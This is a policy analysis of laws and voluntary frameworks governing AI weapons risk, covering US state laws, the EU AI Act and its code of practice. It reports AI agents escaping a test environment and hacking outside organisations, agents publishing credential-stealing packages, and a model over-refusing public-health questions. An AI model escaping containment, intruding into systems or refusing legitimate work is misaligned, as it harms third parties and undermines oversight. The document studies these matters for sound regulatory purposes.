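Advocates of binding rules argue that competition weakens voluntary safeguards, since a company that holds back a model loses customers and influence to companies that do not. Anthropic makes much the same argument in its own policy, saying that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Sofi (2026), in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes*, quotes the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Sofi also quotes GovAI's response that a company which sees a collective problem should, "according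 to its own logic", push for stronger regulation.

That response is hard to rebut, because a rule that binds every competitor removes most of the penalty for being careful, which a voluntary promise cannot do. But there is less evidence of actual damage. Anthropic writes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so the company gave up its pause commitment because of a forecast. National law also leaves part of the problem unsolved. The platform in the chikungunya case sent its users to more permissive models, and users could likewise switch to foreign models if those were permissive and American ones were strict.

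Companies can also rewrite their promises, a separate weakness that would exist even without competitors. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. Its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the oversight trust. Anyone who relied on the 2025 wording had no say in its removal and has no remedy.

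Companies reply that they need flexibility because the science is immature. The record partly supports them. Anthropic found that testing every three months led to rushed work, and a 2023 statute fixing that interval would have kept the rushed tests going. Some revisions strengthened the policy, such as the trust's new powers over outside review. Anthropic also says in its current policy that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, which is a fair description of the field given how much the uplift studies disagree.

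But this is an argument about how much detail to put in a statute. A legislature could forbid companies from releasing a model that can give serious help with weapons unless it has adequate safeguards, and leave a regulator to choose and update the tests. Companies could still choose their methods, but they could no longer drop the duty. The drawback is that a regulator will usually adapt more slowly than the company that built the model, and may choose worse tests.

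### Who checks the work

Sofi compares the weapons specialists whom AI companies are hiring with the inspectors who verify arms treaties. Unlike the inspectors, who answer to governments, the specialists answer to a chief executive who faces market competition and can overrule or dismiss them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention and has 193 member states, would like to work with AI developers but cannot compel them to share test results.

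Anthropic has partly addressed this concern. Its policy provides for outside experts to review some of its risk reports with almost nothing removed, and to publish their disagreements. The company also promises that a third party will review about once a year whether it followed its own procedures. Anthropic selects the reviewers, subject to the trust's approval, and the annual review does not examine whether the outcomes were safe. If the reviewers find that a model is too dangerous, they can say so publicly but cannot stop its release.

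AI companies employ the people who understand the models, which is one defence of self-regulation, but they employ far fewer of the people who understand the weapons. Hersman and Nelson point out that companies lack the classified intelligence needed to understand what states and terrorist groups are trying to do, while governments lack the companies' data on suspicious users. Neither can judge the danger well alone, which supports joint work by people with security clearances. The government could make this work a legal duty if companies declined to take part.

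Another defence is that disclosure could help attackers by revealing which models give useful answers and where the safeguards are weak. Anthropic's September report disclosed some of this information, including that its classifier let most of the venom and toxin work through by design. Anything a company publishes carries this risk, but that is a poor reason to keep the results from an inspector. Under Sofi's proposal, developers would submit CBRN evaluations to an expert body instead of posting them on a company blog.

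The risk of box-ticking deserves more weight than either of these. It is easy to check whether an evaluation was late, but judging whether the testers tried hard enough to draw out a model's abilities takes a skilled team with access to the model. If a law sends in auditors without that skill or access, they will mostly check dates and documents, and companies will learn to produce good documents. Voluntary review has the same weakness, so a mandate improves on it only if the auditors can run their own tests and someone has to act on what they find.

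### Weapons and companies outside the promises

Hersman and Nelson argue that safety work concentrates on a lone attacker who uses AI to start a pandemic, and neglects chemical weapons, improvised explosives and biological agents that do not spread from person to person. These weapons would probably kill fewer people, but some are much easier to make. The technical steps also differ, so a test for one is of little use in assessing another. Sofi makes a similar complaint and adds radiological devices to the list.

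Both pieces date from early 2026, and companies have since filled part of the gap. Anthropic ran a trial with chemists for Mythos 5, Amazon tested all four CBRN domains, and Anthropic's September report mentions new classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development. The comparison of 22 models suggests that chemical coverage is still patchy. Companies can reasonably argue that limited testing effort should go first to the weapons that could kill the most people, and that a law requiring tests for every conceivable threat would spread experts thinly over long checklists. A legislature could avoid most of this problem by naming the four CBRN categories and high-yield explosives, and letting specialists decide how deeply to test each.

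Voluntary safeguards also do not cover developers that choose not to adopt any. Gounder reports that Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, praised Anthropic for catching and publishing the five cases, but called it "more serious bad news" that no US government policy requires developers to assess frontier or biological models for such risks. The chikungunya case shows why a requirement matters even when one company is careful, because Anthropic's classifier worked and the platform looked for a model without an equivalent one. Gounder notes that Anthropic did not disclose which model that was or whether it answered.

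Critics of mandatory rules warn that they favour incumbents. Testing hundreds of people, hiring weapons specialists and paying auditors are fixed costs, which a company with billions in revenue can bear far more easily than a start-up. Anthropic itself recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary burdens. It makes more sense to base the duty on what a model can do than on a company's revenue or headcount, because an exemption based on size would also cover a small developer with a dangerous model. A cheap screening test could release most small developers from further work, and a public body could pay for the full evaluation of models that fail it. Large companies would still have some advantage, but that seems acceptable for rules on mass-casualty weapons.

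### Who bears the costs

Economists call harm that falls on people outside a transaction, such as pollution, a negative externality. A developer earns money from a capable model that readily follows requests, while the victims of an attack would mostly be people who had never used it. If the damage exceeded the developer's assets, the developer could not fully compensate the victims even after losing in court. A company that weighed only its own gains and losses would therefore spend too little on prevention, even if its staff were honest.

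The Journal's report offers some support for this. Executives at OpenAI reportedly told staff that the models should not refuse too often, but according to The Decoder, their stated reason was to avoid blocking health researchers, which has little to do with profit. Over-refusal also harms people outside the transaction, such as those who fall ill because an investigation slowed down. Digi.no reports that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had trouble using Claude to trace a virus outbreak on a cruise ship in 2026 because the model refused questions containing the word "pathogen".

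The best objection to a badly designed rule is that if it punishes developers for dangerous answers but not for useless ones, they will refuse too many requests, which will harm vaccine research and public health. Voluntary safeguards have already led to both dangerous and useless answers at two of the most safety-conscious companies. The venom and toxin cases suggest that better filters will not remove the conflict between safety and usefulness, because a drug designer and a weapons designer can make the same request.

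Vetted access is the most promising way to prevent misuse without blocking legitimate research, and it is easier to run with legal backing. A law could require strict safeguards for the general public and protect developers that give fuller access to properly checked laboratories. It could also require developers to report how often their models refuse legitimate scientific requests, so that regulators see excessive refusals as well as safeguard failures. Vetting also has drawbacks. Independent researchers and laboratories in poorer countries would find it harder to qualify, while a state weapons programme operating through a respectable university might pass.

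The same record partly supports the case for voluntary action. Anthropic and OpenAI both added protections before they had proof that their models were dangerous, which is more than most laws would have required. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit, praised OpenAI's early safeguards for ChatGPT Agent as evidence that there was still time to protect powerful models. A binding minimum need not stop companies from doing more, although some may do only what it requires.

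### OpenAI asks for national rules

On 9 September 2026 OpenAI, through its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, asked Congress to make safety rules mandatory before it adjourned (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). OpenAI wants common protocols for testing and independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity, clear rules on reporting incidents, and monitoring for misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer intended. Developers would have to pass alignment evaluations before deployment and give prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls.

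OpenAI backed four California bills at the same time, including one on screening for biological threats. The state's governor had signed two of them the day before. OpenAI calls its strategy "reverse federalism", in which states build a common standard in practice and Congress later writes it into national law. Six days after the announcement, Lehane endorsed parts of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would require independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* called this the company's first support for a federal mandate of that kind.

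Stanciuc remarks sceptically that a company which asks for regulation usually wants a particular kind. The suspicion is reasonable, because OpenAI can afford every item on its list more easily than a new competitor can, and a single national standard would spare it from following different rules in each state. The request also came less than seven weeks after the Journal's report, when the company had good reason to want a better reputation.

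A more generous reading is that OpenAI was acting on the reasoning GovAI had urged on Anthropic, by asking for limits on itself that would also bind its competitors. Its record fits either account. Stanciuc notes that OpenAI first opposed a California safety law and later pushed to toughen it, which could reflect a change of mind or a wish to shape a law it could no longer prevent. Outsiders will find it hard to establish OpenAI's motives, and these matter less than what it proposed. A rule that protects the public is worth having even if it also helps OpenAI, provided legislators check whether each item in the proposal would still make sense if it did not help the company.

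The list is weak on CBRN weapons. The only mandatory test before deployment that Stanciuc reports concerns alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developer intends. A model that explains a weapon to a novice may be obedient to its user and pass most tests of that kind. The common testing protocols might cover weapons uplift, and the incident rules might have required OpenAI to report the users whose accounts it suspended, but both depend on definitions that Congress would have to write. The list does not clearly require a developer that finds dangerous uplift before release to hold the model back.

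## State disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois

Three states have made some of AI developers' voluntary commitments legally binding. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, although the most important duties in the Illinois law do not apply until 2028. All three laws require the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but let them decide how much protection it provides. California nearly enacted a stricter law in 2024.

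### The veto of SB 1047

California state senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047 to cover AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling mass casualties. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of AI laws, describes other provisions that went well beyond later bills: developers would have needed a way to shut a model down completely, and companies that rent out computing power would have had to check their customers' identities.

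Wiener argued that the bill would hold companies to safety tests they had already promised to run. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio backed it, and later said in Europe's debate on similar rules that companies should not "grade their own homework". According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), critics said the bill's threshold, a fixed amount of computation, would become obsolete, catching routine models while missing smaller, more efficient ones with worrying abilities. Governor Gavin Newsom gave a similar reason when he vetoed the bill in September 2024, warning that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security".

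The objection was fair, but it supported a threshold that officials could adjust. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, uses the same 10²⁶ figure. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that early drafts let the attorney general change the definitions. Under the final law, a state department can only recommend that the legislature change them.

After the veto, Newsom commissioned an expert report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), led by Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Tour Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. It proposed a "trust but verify" approach and warned that transparency would not be enough without independent checks. CSIS reports that legislators added a duty to hire outside evaluators to SB 53 in July 2025, then removed it from the final text. The final law relies much more on trusting developers than on verifying what they say. *California's AI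 Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the law grew weaker after lobbying by the technology industry.

### What SB 53 requires

The enacted text of California's SB 53, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers.

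A large frontier developer must publish a framework describing its approach to ten subjects. The most important for weapons are how it sets and tests thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what mitigations it applies, how it reviews those mitigations before deciding whether to deploy, and how it uses outside assessors. Others include protecting unreleased weights and managing risks from models it uses only internally.

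The developer must also publish a transparency report for each new frontier model, which it can do on the day of release. A large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent of any outside involvement. The developer may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A large developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

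Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Few events trigger these deadlines. An incident counts if a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm, or if someone dies or is injured because the model's weights were tampered with or stolen, or because control of the model was lost. It also counts if a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Dangerous test results and alarming requests from customers don't count. The user who asked ChatGPT about a poison and then spoke of killing their parents would probably not have triggered either deadline.

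The whistleblower clause covers more than the reporting duty does. Staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing critical safety incidents may report a "specific and substantial danger" to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager, even if the company has broken no rule, and the employer may not retaliate. If an employee shows in court that the report contributed to a dismissal, the employer has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. The clause does not protect leaks to journalists, and an engineer on another team who saw the same danger would have to rely on general employment law.

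### When a risk counts as catastrophic

Much of this depends on the definition of "catastrophic risk", which New York and Illinois copied almost word for word. For example, a hypothetical company with $2 billion in revenue trains a model using 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Before release, its testers find that people with one college chemistry course can use the model to plan a chemical attack, and experts rate the model's help as equal to a specialist's. They estimate that a successful attack would kill or seriously injure 80 people.

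**Scale.** The law requires a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Deaths and injuries count together, so a combined total of 80 is enough. But the harm has to come from a single incident. If the same help were more likely to lead to ten separate attacks with 20 victims each, the risk would fall outside the definition, even though the total would be 200.

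The act requires the risk to be "foreseeable and material" and the company's conduct to "materially contribute" to the harm, though the model does not have to be the only cause. The test results make the risk foreseeable. Materiality is harder to establish because the act sets no minimum probability, and the company could argue that hardly anyone wants to carry out such an attack.

**Type of help.** The model must provide "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon. The experts' ratings would be good evidence on this point. The weapons clause would not cover a plan for a conventional bomb, however many people the bomb could kill. Separate clauses cover cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade control.

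The act excludes risks from information that anyone could already find "in a substantially similar form" elsewhere, which works a little like an uplift test. The output of other foundation models (the act's term for general-purpose models) does not count as such a source, so the company could not defend itself by pointing out that a competitor's model gives the same answer.

The exclusion would probably decide the case. The company would argue that every fact in the answers appears in some textbook or journal, and the state would reply that no textbook contains a plan adapted to one person's equipment and mistakes. The act doesn't specify whether "information" means the separate facts or the assembled advice. The state has the better reading, because experts learn most of what they know from published work, and excluding all of it would leave the clause on expert-level assistance covering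 very little.

### How a promise becomes binding

SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. If the company in the example had promised not to release such a model until outside testers approved its safeguards, releasing it without their approval would be unlawful, and the attorney general could sue. The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, except for reasonable statements made in good faith.

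This means the legislature does not have to rewrite the statute whenever better tests appear. The American Enterprise Institute credits the laws with holding developers to their safety commitments.

The weakness of SB 53 is that a company can promise very little. If its framework says only that it will consider proportionate safeguards, the company can consider them, decide that its usual filters are enough, and release the model. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that even when a company finds a substantial risk, the act contains "no requirement to mitigate that risk in any way". That is true of the act itself, although any mitigation the framework promises is binding. The group also suggests that a company could openly say it does essentially nothing about these risks. It is less clear that the act allows this, because it defines a framework as protocols to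 "manage, assess, and mitigate" them. The attorney general could argue that an empty document does not qualify, though a weak but genuine one almost certainly would.

SB 53 also lets developers change their frameworks. After a material change, a developer has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification, which needs no one's approval. The law allows changes such as Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its pause commitment. On a literal reading, a company could rewrite its framework, release a model under the new terms and publish its justification weeks later.

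The mechanism also gives companies a reason to make vague promises. Under SB 53, a company that ran evaluations late, as Anthropic did in 2024, could face a penalty, while a competitor that had promised only to test "regularly" would not. The act reduces this incentive by tying the penalty to the severity of the violation, but a cautious lawyer would still advise a client to promise less.

### What New York and Illinois add

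New York nearly set a minimum standard. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 required companies to have reasonable safeguards and to avoid releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaces the original provisions with ones closely resembling SB 53 and omits the release standard. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size. A first violation will cost a developer at most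 $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one at most $3 million instead of $30 million.

The amended act still improves on California's in some respects. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has happened or learning enough to reasonably believe it has. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by the large developers, will receive the reports and can write rules, including further reporting and publication requirements. Frameworks must describe "in detail" how a company handles each subject, so the office has some basis for rejecting vague ones.

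Large developers must also file a statement of their ownership and contacts before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. Unlike a licensing law, the act gives the office no power to reject a complete statement on the ground that the model is dangerous.

Illinois went further on verification with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, single out its requirement for an annual independent audit, which neither California nor New York imposes. The filing and whistleblower duties begin in 2027, and the framework and audit duties in 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

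| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if danger to life is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | Optional | Optional | Every year from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes | No | Yes |
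| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the Senate sent to the House, sets rules for the audit. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor must have experience with specialists in frontier-model safety and gets access to unredacted documents. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report. These provisions would make it much harder for a developer to ignore its own framework unnoticed.

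But the auditor checks compliance with the act's framework and disclosure duties, not whether the model is safe. A developer with a weak framework could pass every year. The bill also does not require auditors to run their own tests, so much of their work may be reading the company's records.

Law firms disagree about the combined effect of the three laws. Davis Wright Tremaine sees a de facto national standard, while Levi and colleagues see an emerging patchwork. Both are partly right. A company can write one framework for all three states because the definitions match, but it will report to different offices on different deadlines. Congress could displace all three laws.

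### The first year in California

There is little public evidence yet on how SB 53 is working. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the state's first annual summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports are due from 1 January 2027. New York's first summary is due a year later.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report released in November by a Carnegie Endowment group, examines how to implement SB 53. It defends the law as a way to gather evidence before legislators commit to detailed rules that may prove wrong. But it treats some basic questions as open, including which companies the law should cover, how much detail frameworks should contain and how officials should sort incident reports. It also concludes that California needs stronger arrangements for evaluating models and better information about serious incidents. Cuéllar, a member of the group,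 has since moved to Anthropic, and another contributor has moved to the state office that receives the incident reports.

Outsiders can rarely see how much computation a developer used, so a citizen or journalist could not easily check whether the law covers a particular model. CSIS cites public estimates from May 2026 that put only three models above 10²⁶ operations, but the true number may be higher.

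California has begun to act against one developer, OpenAI, though over cybersecurity rather than weapons. In August 2026 Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation into an incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and in late September he subpoenaed OpenAI. His office said in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) that it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law. On 16 November he sued OpenAI in San Francisco (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*, 2026). His announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

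Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the suit alleges deception about safety as well as public nuisance, an old doctrine against conduct that endangers a community. The nuisance claim does not depend on SB 53, and no penalty under the act had become public by early December. The incident also shows a gap in the act's reporting duty, because an AI agent's break-in to another company's systems may not count as a critical safety incident if it injures no one and causes no vast damage, unless the agent also deceived its own developer. That gap supports the Carnegie group's call for fuller reporting.

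### Fines and revenue

The penalties are small for companies of this size. California's maximum fine of $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue, or about 17 hours' worth, for a developer that only just qualifies as large. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, it is about 26 minutes' worth. Delaying a major model by a week could cost far more, so a company that considered only the fine would release the model and pay. New York's original maximum for a first violation would have been a stronger deterrent, at 2 per cent of annual revenue for a developer at the threshold.

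Two things soften this criticism. The California act caps the penalty for each violation but does not explain how to count violations, so a company that breaks several promises could owe several penalties. A public finding that a developer ignored its own safety plan could also drive away customers and help people who sue it under other laws. But these effects depend on someone discovering the breach, and California has no routine inspection. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty.

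Smaller developers face even less pressure to comply. A company with less than $500 million in revenue that trains a frontier model must still report critical incidents and publish a basic transparency report, but none of the three acts sets a civil penalty for failing to do so.

### What happens to the company in the example

The company that found its model could give expert-level help with a chemical attack must do whatever its framework promises. If it releases the model, it must also publish a summary of its assessment, but it does not have to report the finding to any authority beforehand, because nobody has yet been harmed. Unless its framework promises it, the state laws would not require the company to delay the release or fix the model. The same is true if it publishes the weights, and its transparency report could appear the same day people start downloading copies.

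Until then, the company's own staff would be most likely to know. Safety employees could report the finding to the attorney general under the California or Illinois act. The public would see only a redacted summary. From 2028, an auditor under the Illinois act could examine the full record, perhaps months after the release.

If the company ignored the finding, the consequences would depend mostly on what it had already promised in writing. Breaking a specific promise could bring a penalty of up to $1 million in any of the three states once their framework duties apply, and so could omitting the assessment from the transparency report. If the company had promised little and disclosed the result accurately, it would face no penalty under these acts. None of them lets an official stop the release.

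## The European Union's AI Act and its code of practice

The European Union's AI Act lets officials order a developer to make a model safer or take it off the market, which none of the three US state laws allows. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models began to apply a year later. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to enforce those duties through its AI Office since 2 August 2026.

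### How the Act reaches weapons

Article 55 sets the main duties for the most advanced models. It applies to any "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" and does not mention weapons. A systemic risk must be specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and it must be able to spread at scale. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or through foreseeable harm to interests such as public health and security. The Act's preamble cites help with CBRN weapons as an example. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) also lists CBRN incidents among the large-scale harms that developers must address.

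A model can enter this category in two ways, according to the law firm Steptoe. The Act presumes that a model belongs there if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the US state laws. The Commission can also designate a smaller model, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts. Neither route depends on the developer's revenue.

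Taylor Wessing, another law firm, explains that a developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold, and that the Commission can change the threshold without a new act of parliament. The Commission may soon need to do so. The experts who drafted Europe's code of practice assumed that the duties would fall on only about 5 to 15 companies. But in a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10²⁵ operations within a few years.

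The definition of systemic risk could also become too narrow. As the best models improve, help that only they could once give becomes common. A developer might then argue that its model's help with a known weapon is no longer "specific to" the most advanced capabilities, even though the help is as dangerous as before.

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces the four duties. A developer must evaluate its model, including by attacking it as a hostile user would. It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and intrusion. The duty to mitigate is the biggest difference from California's SB 53, which enforces only the mitigations a company has promised. Article 55 requires mitigation regardless of the company's promises, though it does not specify how much risk may remain.

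### What the code asks for before release

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) fills in much of the missing detail. Independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting of its safety and security chapter, which names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The CBRN entry covers attacks and accidents, including cases where a model significantly lowers the barriers for malicious actors or significantly increases the impact they could achieve, at any stage from design to use.

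This is broader than the American definition of catastrophic risk. It has no minimum number of casualties and does not require "expert-level" help. It can also cover help to specialists, whom most uplift trials leave out, if that help would make an attack much worse. It includes all four CBRN categories, so a signatory cannot leave out radiological and nuclear weapons the way Anthropic's and OpenAI's own thresholds do.

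Before releasing a model, a signatory has to go through six steps:

1. **Adopt a framework.** The company finalises its safety framework at least two weeks before release and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of finalising it.
2. **Set thresholds.** It defines measurable levels of CBRN capability, including at least one that the model has not reached, and describes the safeguards each level would need.
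3. **Test the model.** It uses state-of-the-art methods, which may include human uplift studies, and tries to draw out the model's full abilities.
4. **Estimate the risk.** It estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. When it judges whether the risk is acceptable, it leaves a safety margin for weak tests and for safeguards that might fail.
5. **Decide.** It proceeds only if the risk is acceptable. Otherwise it holds back or restricts the model, adds safeguards and assesses the risk again.
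6. **Report.** It sends the AI Office a report explaining why the risk is acceptable and what would invalidate that conclusion. The report includes all relevant test results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test.

The fifth step resembles the release standard that New York removed from its RAISE Act. But the company decides what counts as acceptable, within limits that the code describes only in general terms. The AI Office does not approve the decision in advance. It receives the report by the day of release, or up to 15 business days later if it has an interim report and believes the company is acting in good faith. Users could have the model for three weeks before officials see the full test results.

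After a model's release, companies must give independent evaluators free access to it and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is about as safe as one that has already been assessed. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the code's rules for publishing their findings. They must also update the report at least every six months for their most capable models, with a few exceptions, and complete an update before releasing any change that undermines the original safety argument.

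### An optional code with binding duties beneath it

Signing the code is voluntary. Under Article 55, signatories may rely on it to demonstrate compliance, while other developers must show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of meeting the same duties. Signing does not guarantee immunity, because under the code's own terms adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

This arrangement avoids the main weakness of company frameworks. Anthropic could drop its pause commitment in February 2026 without breaking any law, but a company that left the code would still have to satisfy Article 55. The company would also lose some goodwill, since the Commission has promised signatories "increased trust" and says it will focus on checking that they follow the code.

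The first signatories, listed in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI (European Commission, 2025). Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta had refused to sign in July, objecting that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. For weapons risks, xAI's partial signature matters little because it accepted the relevant chapter. Meta has to show the Commission by other means that any model it has in the systemic-risk category complies with the Act.

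### Powers, fines and first investigations

The AI Office can demand documents, get access to a model to run its own evaluations, and require a developer to reduce a risk. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls informal "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice and keeps formal powers for cases where the dialogues are not enough.

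The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The Commission can fine a company that it finds has intentionally or negligently breached the Act's duties, given misleading information, refused access to a model or ignored an order to reduce a risk. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum is $600 million, or about 11 days' revenue, compared with about 26 minutes' revenue for a violation of SB 53.

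The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that EU lawmakers completed in July 2026, did not delay these powers. The consolidated text of the European Commission's *Article 101* keeps the 3 per cent ceiling for general-purpose models. The Chinese business outlet Yicai reports that the package postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, a separate category that covers uses such as recruitment and medical devices, until December 2027 and August 2028. The package also banned systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent.

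Staffing may limit enforcement more than the law does. According to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people just before the enforcement powers took effect. The code's drafters had recommended 100 for the AI safety unit. Fortune (2026) reported that the AI Office was adding 38 people, though they will monitor companies of every kind. Testing for CBRN uplift needs specialists whom AI companies also want to hire.

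Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies prevent theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Evaluator access and monitoring after release are also central to preventing weapons misuse.

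In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. An OpenAI agent had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient. By early December, the Commission had not announced a fine against either company or a public case about weapons assistance.

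### When an incident counts as serious

The duty to report serious incidents depends on a definition that legislators wrote for AI systems, meaning products set up for particular uses. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* explains that the original proposal regulated these systems, and that legislators added rules for the underlying models after ChatGPT appeared but did not adapt the definition.

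An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes: death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The institute applies this list to the Hugging Face break-in. Nobody was hurt, Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure under EU law, and the public record shows no sufficiently serious breach of fundamental rights. That leaves harm to property, which here seems to mean physical objects. On a literal reading, the developer therefore did not have to report that its AI agents had broken into another company's systems.

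In its guidelines, the Commission tries to close the gap by treating serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. The code does the same and gives signatories five days to report one. The institute finds this reading persuasive because reporting is meant to keep regulators informed about dangerous models. But neither document binds the courts, and companies have not reported consistently. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face incident, but not about one in May 2026 in which its agents flooded a public software registry with hundreds of packages, some designed to steal users' credentials.

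The same definition is a problem for weapons assistance, and the Commission's reading does not help there. If a model contributes to a poisoning that kills one person, a signatory has ten days to report the model's involvement, whereas California's category for catastrophic harm has a far higher threshold. But if a model gives someone a workable plan and the police stop them in time, none of the four outcomes has occurred, so the duty to report does not apply. A pre-release test showing serious uplift does not trigger it either. The ChatGPT user who spoke of killing their parents would probably fall outside this duty too, unless somebody came to harm.

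The code gives signatories a partial substitute. A near miss, which it defines as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not, may require a company to update its report on the model. The AI Office could learn of a foiled attack this way. But the company decides whether the near miss undermines its safety argument, and it only has to update the report within a "reasonable" time after becoming aware of the problem.

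The institute proposes extending incident reporting to any material increase in the risks named in the code, including CBRN risks. Clearer guidelines from the AI Office could achieve much of this without new legislation. Under the proposal, a company would have to report a test result that sharply raised its estimate of the danger, even if nobody had been hurt. This would produce some false alarms, but an early warning is more useful than a prompt report after an attack.

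### Are the rules too heavy or too vague?

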